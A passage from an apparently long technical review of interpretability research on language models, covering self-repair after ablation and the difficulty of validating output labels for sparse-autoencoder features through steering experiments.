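To check, they kept the fitted lines fixed and tested two new doses, λ = +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% of the variance in the new measurements in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, 90% in Qwen and 91% in Llama. This is good evidence against a sharp threshold in most units, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because both new doses lay between doses already used in the fit and a quadratic curve predicted the results more accurately. The responses are evidently smooth and roughly proportional to the dose, with some curvature. Only 10 of the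 68 units stayed on their lines beyond λ = −1.

The weights provide separate evidence that these units are connected to the core. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output direction tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Ablation doesn't change the weights, so it can't have created this connection. But the alignment doesn't show whether a unit opposes or relays the core's output, and it correlates with the unit's ordinary contribution about as strongly as with the slope.

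Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 small heads that supply the right name. Of ten later heads that the core could influence, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, was seven times as steep as the next and belonged to a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever name the model is about to predict. A second suppressing head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues included the first suppressing head in the core, because the first head's response had been distorting the measurement of the second's.

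Five of the seven heads were among those that researchers had classified as backups. Their negative slopes reflect a sensitivity to the core that exists before the ablation, but the heads can still support the right name in the normal model. Suppose a head has own = +3 and γ = −2. It contributes +1 in the normal model and +3 when the core's signal is gone, so the core reduces its support without reversing it. This fits the finding by Gong and colleagues that the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the ablation.

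This account also helps explain self-repair. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a model should be robust to damage that never occurs in normal use, especially since it wasn't trained with parts of the network randomly disabled. If the later components respond to the core on every ordinary run, they don't need to have developed to compensate for damage.

### The same ablation can give different doses

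Ordinary ablations can be placed on the same scale. Suppose a core neuron has an average value of 4 over the whole dataset. On one pair of prompts it is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, and on another pair it is 5 and 4. The table gives the dose on the true prompt:

| Replacement value | Dose when the pair is 6 and 2 | Dose when the pair is 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's midpoint | 0 | 0 |
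| The false prompt's value | −1 | −1 |
| The dataset average, 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | −9 |

Mean-ablation removes the core's signal on the first pair but fully reverses it on the second. Zero-ablation overshoots on both. The result of replacing the value with one from a random prompt of the same kind depends on chance, since a true statement leaves the dose near +1 and a false one takes it to about −1. Real doses also vary widely. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that mean-ablating the two core heads in GPT-2 would put one head's dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs, and the other's on 8%.

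Two researchers could therefore remove the same component, use different replacement values and find different amounts of self-repair on the same prompt. Neither result would be the general effect of removing the component. Variation in dose may also explain some of the token-to-token noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, since they replaced each head's output with that head's output on unrelated text.

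These differences largely cancel when summed over paired prompts. A constant that gives a dose of −2 on the true prompt gives +2 on the false one, so if the response is linear, the two core terms cancel and only "own" remains. For the Gemma neuron, any constant replacement within the linear range would leave a total contribution of −0.44. An ordinary ablation can therefore remove the neuron's opposition, but it can't produce the reversal in the table, because that requires moving the core in opposite directions on the two prompts.

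### One explanation or several

Ahmad and colleagues present their law as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide a useful check, because they split self-repair into parts that add up to the whole. They removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL on the same kind of name task. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the gap between the two names:

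- 0.32 came from suppressing heads, which suppressed the right name less;
- 0.51 came from the net change in all other heads and MLPs;
- the remaining 0.14 came from the final normalisation.

The first two parts could follow Ahmad and colleagues' law, since a head that suppresses less and a head that contributes more can both have negative slopes. Gupta and colleagues didn't vary the dose, so their results don't show whether the responses were proportional to it. The third part is a different mechanism, because normalisation rescales every component's contribution, whether or not that component reads the removed heads.

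Ahmad and colleagues examined normalisation and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units they checked. But they replaced the core's value with another rather than deleting it, and they accept that normalisation matters more when an intervention shortens the residual stream. The law is a plausible account of how many later components respond, but not a complete account of self-repair.

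The amount of repair also depends on the model. In each of six Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits directly. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, so it favoured the right name slightly more than before. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. Judged by ablation alone, the heads would seem useless in the smallest model and important in the largest, although their direct contributions were equal.

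The difference arises partly because the small model had more suppression to release than the larger one, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot the right answer in their middle layers and that suppression then corrects it. In the four smaller models, the gap between the names did rise above its final value partway through and then fall, but it didn't in the two largest. They haven't tested this explanation by intervening during training.

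A small net response can also conceal large individual ones. In a further test on the 12-billion-parameter model, removing heads that contributed 0.85 logits to the answer lowered its support by 0.58 logits, while the other attention heads' direct contributions rose by only 0.07 in total. When Gupta and colleagues held the heads that had responded most at their normal outputs, the loss grew to 0.88, which shows that those heads had been compensating for the removal.

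The evidence for a linear law is narrower than the evidence for self-repair. It comes from one true-or-false task and one circuit in GPT-2 small. In the larger models, most of the units were neurons chosen because their vocabulary was easy to read, so the ratio of 52 opposing units to 16 relaying ones may not hold elsewhere. Each slope is also an average over prompts of one kind. Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons do the repair on different prompts, which suggests that a unit's slope could change with context.

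Ahmad and colleagues didn't test SAE features. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer can cancel one direction and amplify another. An ablation could therefore understate one feature's direct contribution and overstate another's. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers restore missing features as well as lost logits.

The results also don't rule out true backups, which are components that barely respond to small upstream changes but become active after an ablation. To find a backup for an SAE feature, an experimenter could lower the feature in small steps from its natural value on matched prompts and look for a later component that starts to respond only once the feature has fallen partway.

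## Why output labels are harder to validate than input labels

A feature's effect depends on many conditions. Anyone testing an output label has to choose most of them before starting, and a different choice can change whether the label passes. An input label is easier to test because it describes how the model behaves without any intervention.

### Predicting activations and predicting effects

To test an input label, researchers give it to a second language model, the scorer, along with passages of text, and ask which passages activate the feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call this detection. In most of their comparisons, they used 100 passages that activated the feature, spread evenly over ten levels of activation, and 100 that didn't. They knew the right answers because they had run the model being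 studied over the text and stored the activations.

For an output label, the researcher has to produce the evidence by intervening, which takes several decisions:

| Choice | Testing an input label | Testing an output label |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | None | Adding, clamping, scaling or ablating |
| Strength and sign | Whatever values the feature takes | Up to the experimenter |
| Text | A sample of ordinary text | Prompts where the feature is active, inactive or both |
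| Position | Wherever the feature is active | The last token, every token or only the generated ones |
| Measure | Active or inactive | Logits, probabilities, or a judge's reading of the text |

Two researchers can usually settle a disagreement about an input label by agreeing on a collection of text. Using the same prompts may not settle a disagreement about an output label, because the results can also depend on how each researcher intervenes. For instance, one might add the feature at every token and the other only at the last.

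### The cost of covering the settings

Suppose a researcher tests each feature with 20 prompts, six strengths and both signs. That makes 240 generated texts per feature, or about 15.7 million for a dictionary of 65,536 features, and covers only one kind of intervention at one layer. At 25 tokens per text, the model would generate 393 million tokens. Paulo and colleagues needed only one sample of 10 million tokens to collect activations. A single pass over the text is enough for every feature because the SAE's encoder computes all the activations together, whereas amplifying two features in the same run would mix their effects.

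Output tests are expensive for reasons other than the scorer's work. For each feature, the scorer reads about 17,000 tokens to run detection on 100 passages. For an output test, it reads 240 short texts, which come to about 6,000 tokens plus the prompts and instructions. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for a 70-billion-parameter scorer, detection for the whole dictionary would cost about $385.

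Writing an output label can take very little computation. The logit lens needs one matrix multiplication and no run of the model. Clamping takes more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling every MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B takes about 10^14 operations by clamping and 4 × 10^16 by collecting the most activating passages. But their clamping method runs each feature on 32 prompts of 32 tokens, and at the number of operations per token implied by their figure for activating passages, 10^14 operations would cover only about eight features. Clamping a full dictionary of 65,536 features would require processing 67 million tokens, compared with 3.2 million for collecting the activating passages.

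Measuring next-token logits takes much less compute than generating text, but researchers still need a separate run for each combination of feature, prompt, strength and sign.

### Input labels go wrong too

Labels based only on a feature's highest activations are often too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "buffer" and similar words. Given the top examples, their labelling model produced a label about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it produced a label that also covered film buffs and the television character Buffy, and this label scored 0.93. For another feature, the broad sample produced a worse label. The label from the top examples was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89, while the label from the broad sample was a vague one about prepositions and articles and scored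 0.54.

A test that used only the top examples would have missed the first problem. It also wouldn't help with features that rarely activate on the text. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of features per layer were active on at most 200 of the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. With a sample closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%.

Output labels can help find inputs that activate a feature when none are known. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead because no text in its sample had activated them. They built new prompts from the features' output labels and the tokens those labels were based on, and activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features.

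An input label that passes on one sample of text may fail on another. This is a familiar sampling problem, and testing on more varied text reduces it. But more text doesn't help researchers choose the steering strength at which to test an output label.

### Intervention scoring

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues also proposed one of the first automatic tests of output labels. For each feature, they sampled 40 passages that activated it and cut each at the first token where the feature was active. They used 10 to write the label and kept 30 for the test. The model then continued each test passage for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's direction added from the last token of the cut passage onwards.

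The scorer read each continuation and assigned a probability to the label. The score is

S = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | normal text)

If the label's probability is 0.01 after the normal text and 0.04 after the steered text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4.

A very strong edit makes almost any direction easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compared features at a fixed size of effect. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the normal and steered predictions for the next token, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For two tokens that start out equally likely, a divergence of 0.25 corresponds to a shift to about 81:19, and 0.5 to about 90:10. For each feature, they searched for the steering strength that brought the divergence within about 10% of the target.

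Labels for real SAE features scored higher than labels for random directions, and higher than the same labels shuffled between features. Features with poor input labels tended to have slightly better output scores. One such feature made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but its inputs had no simple description.

The two baselines make this good evidence that the labels carry information about the features' effects. But fixing the KL divergence can make the edits to the model's state very unequal, because a feature with little influence on the output has to be pushed much further to reach the target, perhaps far outside its natural range. The prompts are also favourable, since the feature is already active at the end of each one. A high score therefore supports the label on average across 30 contexts that suit the feature, but doesn't show what the feature does in other contexts.

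### Matching a label to steered text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the test multiple choice. They clamped the feature while the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. They used four clamping values, two positive and two negative, chosen to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. This produced 12 texts. They did the same for two other randomly chosen features, and a judging model had to choose which of the three sets matched the label.

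A judge guessing at random would pick the right set a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time with input labels and 56% with output labels from the logit lens. If the judge either recognised the right set or guessed at random, it recognised the set for about 24% of features from their input labels and 35% from their output labels. On that assumption, most labels of either kind gave the judge no usable information about the steered text.

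Passing the test is also weak evidence that a label is precise. A judge could use any of the labels "coffee", "drinks", "breakfast" or "tea" to pick out a coffee feature from features for tax law and punctuation. Because the judge sees all 12 texts together, one revealing text may decide the answer, and the result doesn't show which prompt, strength or sign produced that text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the evaluation fairly noisy and tested thousands of features to compensate. That works for comparing labelling methods, but it doesn't make the verdict on any one feature more reliable.

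### The output score

Arad and colleagues reduced the test to a single forward pass. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature with a steering factor of 10. Then they look up the 20 tokens that the logit lens lists for the feature and find the one that the model now ranks highest. The output score compares

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the best listed token with and without steering. Since a likely token has a rank near the top of a very long list, a high score is almost the same as that token's probability after steering.

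A feature whose listed tokens were forms of "hair" scored 0.81. Moderate steering made the model write about a girl's messy hair, and stronger steering made it repeat the word. Another feature, whose listed tokens were forms of "primary", scored 0.000005. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". This effect is intelligible, but it isn't reflected in the score, which covers only the listed tokens and so leaves out "school".

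The score is useful for choosing features to steer with. The AxBench benchmark gives each steered answer a combined rating from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues' average rating rose from 0.29 with no filter to 0.55 when they dropped features whose score was below 0.1. Asking the model to include the concept, instead of steering it, earned a rating of 1.08.

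The score is weaker as evidence for a label. It uses one prompt and one strength, and a strong enough push along any direction produces that direction's logit-lens tokens. A factor of 10 evidently isn't strong enough to do this for most features, since a threshold of only 0.01 excluded about 60% of them. But the highest scores could still partly reflect how close the edit came to the strength at which any direction would produce its own tokens. Running random directions of the same length through the same test would show how much.

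### How well input scores predict steering

If good input labels reliably went with useful output effects, researchers could skip most of this work. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well a judge could predict activations from the features' input labels. They then steered with 100 of its features and rated the results as AxBench does.

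The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). In about 65% of SAE pairs, the SAE with better input labels was also better for steering, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 active features per token, it was −0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its top next token. This criterion does not use the label, yet it raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.13 to 0.33 out of 2, compared with 0.23 when features were selected by output score. Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22). This drop may partly reflect the selection procedure, which tried several groups of features per SAE and kept the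 one that steered best.

The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it can't give the odds that a particular well-labelled feature will steer well. Better input labels may also be more informative about output effects. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to the tags that users gave Stack Exchange posts. Even when features were chosen from this activation evidence alone, steering tended to produce the tagged topic. Input labels can reasonably guide the search for output effects, but a correlation of 0.30 is far too weak for them to replace testing.

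### What ordinary text can't reveal

Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this gap. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but adding to it does nothing. More generally, an edit may move the state in a direction in which it never varies on ordinary text. They prove that activations and outputs on ordinary text then can't determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect without further assumptions about the model. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in such directions, partly because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time.

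They measured the gap on tasks such as completing a country's language or adding two numbers, using one SAE in each of four models. For each feature, they fitted a line that predicted the log-probability of the right answer from the amount of the feature's direction at the last token. They then steered with the features that had the steepest lines. The lines typically overstated the effect of a small steering step by a factor of 130 to 400, depending on the model, and had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of features. Noise in the fitted slopes could explain many of the wrong signs but not all, because the slope and the steering effect had opposite signs in 22 of the 80 cases where both were clearly different from zero.

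The first-order approximation, calculated from the model's gradient, correctly predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the fitted lines. The figures for the lines include many features that were never active at the last token, for which the line predicts no change. A single gradient calculation on a prompt gives this approximation for every feature in the dictionary.

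This is the closest output-side equivalent of the single pass that works for every input label. It covers only one chosen answer at a time and describes the effects of small edits only.

### Evidence that the sign of an effect is stable

The effects of small edits help predict at least the sign of the effects of larger ones. Guo and colleagues steered features by larger amounts and checked whether the effect on the answer still had the sign that the gradient predicted. They measured each step in standard deviations of the feature's score among prompts with the same task, answer and length. The table counts pairs of a feature and a task.

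| Step | Features chosen by an importance test | Features with the steepest lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 753 of 756 | 380 of 380 |
| 5 standard deviations | 739 of 756 | 380 of 380 |
| 10 standard deviations | 712 of 756 | 379 of 380 |

This is evidence for stability. A feature can reverse its effect as strength rises, as the neuron example showed, but in these tasks reversals were rare even at steps 40 times as large as the one in the small-step test. A label such as "adding this direction makes the correct answer more likely on this task" would usually have remained true at the larger steps.

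The steps were small, however. For the features with the steepest lines, a quarter of a standard deviation typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent, so ten standard deviations would change it by perhaps 1% to 4%. Guo and colleagues also tried adding each feature's highest observed activation. The effect's sign still matched the linear estimate in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and group of features, but its size differed from the estimate by more than half in 4% to 24%. At five times the highest activation, the size differed by that much in 39% to 74% of cases.

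Their measure also hides some instability. They steered in both directions, subtracted one result from the other and averaged the differences over the prompts for each task. If adding the feature raises the answer's log-probability by 3 and subtracting it raises it by 1, the difference is positive, which wrongly suggests that subtracting the feature lowers the log-probability. They also tracked only one answer, so their results are compatible with the inconsistent effects Duan found across the whole vocabulary. Together, the two studies suggest that a label about one named outcome on one kind of prompt is much safer than a label about everything the feature does.

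### When the judge sees the concept only in broken text

Most tests of longer outputs rely on a language model to judge whether the concept is present. If the model checks only for the concept, it will count "hair hair hair" as a success because the text is about hair. A feature can therefore pass the test even if its concept appears only at intervention strengths that make the writing incoherent.

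Checks for broken text may miss a loss of word variety. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found settings where the usual detectors, which look for loops and odd lengths, flagged none of the outputs, although word variety had dropped to a third of its normal level. Scoring text by how predictable it is can even favor repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Arad and colleagues choose steering factors partly by predictability, but they first discard any factor that produces more than three of the listed tokens per text on average, which should help exclude repetitive outputs.

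Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also show why changes in kind are hard to establish when steering breaks the text. They steered a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose input label was an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of answers to questions about its identity. At a strength of +500, about a third of the average length of the residual stream vector on the prompt, it wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B at −200 replaced the disclaimers with talk of what "we" do, and that text passed every check. They screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen for similar switches and found none, because the strengths that changed the style also damaged the text.

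Averages can hide the same problem. If half the outputs at some strength contain the concept and half are coherent, there may be no output that meets both conditions. The relevant measure is the share of outputs that are coherent and contain the concept. This share still depends on the judge's instructions, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found when their judge counted gloomy words as evil.

### When tuning the strength selects for success

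Features take effect at different steering strengths, so a test at one fixed strength misses the effects of some of them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) steers every feature at a strength of 5 on three prompts and counts the steering as successful if a judge rates the change towards the expected concept at least 4 out of 5. A feature that only starts to work at a strength of 8 fails this test, even if its label is right.

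The obvious remedy is to choose the strength separately for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen try 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, on 20 instructions. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes starting at 15 and lowering the strength in steps until the output stops repeating itself. Both procedures make sense if the goal is to control a model.

Testing a label at more settings gives it more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a feature has no relevant effect, but the judge wrongly reports one at 5% of settings. With six strengths and two signs, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, if the errors are independent. With 20 strengths and one sign, it is 64%.

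Choosing the strength on some prompts and testing it on others largely removes this problem. Wang and colleagues use five instructions to choose the strength and five to test it, and Jørgensen and Hansen use repeated cross-validation, which rotates the instructions between the two roles. But a test on new prompts still supports only the claim that some strength works. A feature that works at one of 20 strengths can get the same score as one that works at 15 of them, although the second has a far more stable effect. Reporting the result at every strength tried would show the difference and require no extra runs.

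### Writing an output label that can fail

"Promotes hair" is hard to refute, because whoever proposed it can always blame a failure on the wrong prompt or strength. For the hair feature that Arad and colleagues found at layer 22 of Gemma 2, a testable version might read:

> When a new English sentence describes a person and stops before a noun, adding the feature's direction at the last token raises the logit of "hair" relative to the average logit of 20 other words for body parts and clothes. The direction is added at 0.5 or 1 times the feature's highest activation on ordinary text. The rise occurs on at least 90% of the sentences at each strength, and its average is greater at 1 than at 0.5. None of 20 random directions of the same length, and at most one of 20 other features added at the same strengths, has an average effect at least half as large.

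The label is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Each part excludes one of the excuses:

| Part of the label | In the example | Failure that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Adding the direction at the last token | The effect needs an edit at every token |
| Range | 0.5 to 1 times the highest natural activation | The effect appears only at extreme strengths |
| Contexts | New sentences about a person | The label fits only the prompts used to write it |
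| Expected change | "Hair" gains on similar words in 90% of sentences | A few prompts produce the whole average |
| Controls | Random directions and other features | Any edit of this size has the same effect |

Comparing "hair" with similar words matters because an edit that raised all of them equally would support the label "people's appearance" rather than "hair". The share of sentences in which the edit works is also important, since many steering vectors have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some prompts.

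The effects of random-direction controls need to be measured, since random directions also damage text. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, they reduced the text's usual variety of words by a third when they distorted the residual stream as much as the features did. Suppressing three features together still caused a different kind of damage, turning 7 of 72 texts into skeletons of placeholder words, such as recipes with no ingredients, while random directions did so in 6 of 2,400. Suppressing any one of the three at the same coefficient left recipes and other unrelated tasks intact, so a label for a single feature should also state that the others were not suppressed.

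Testing the hair label on 100 sentences takes 200 edited runs of one token each, plus 8,000 for the controls. Researchers can share some of the control runs between features that they steer at similar strengths. The label covers neither ablation nor free writing. To claim that the model relies on the feature when it writes about hair, researchers would have to add a sentence to the label and test that claim separately at natural values. If the effect held at full strength but not at half, they would have to narrow the range in the label and test the new version on new sentences.
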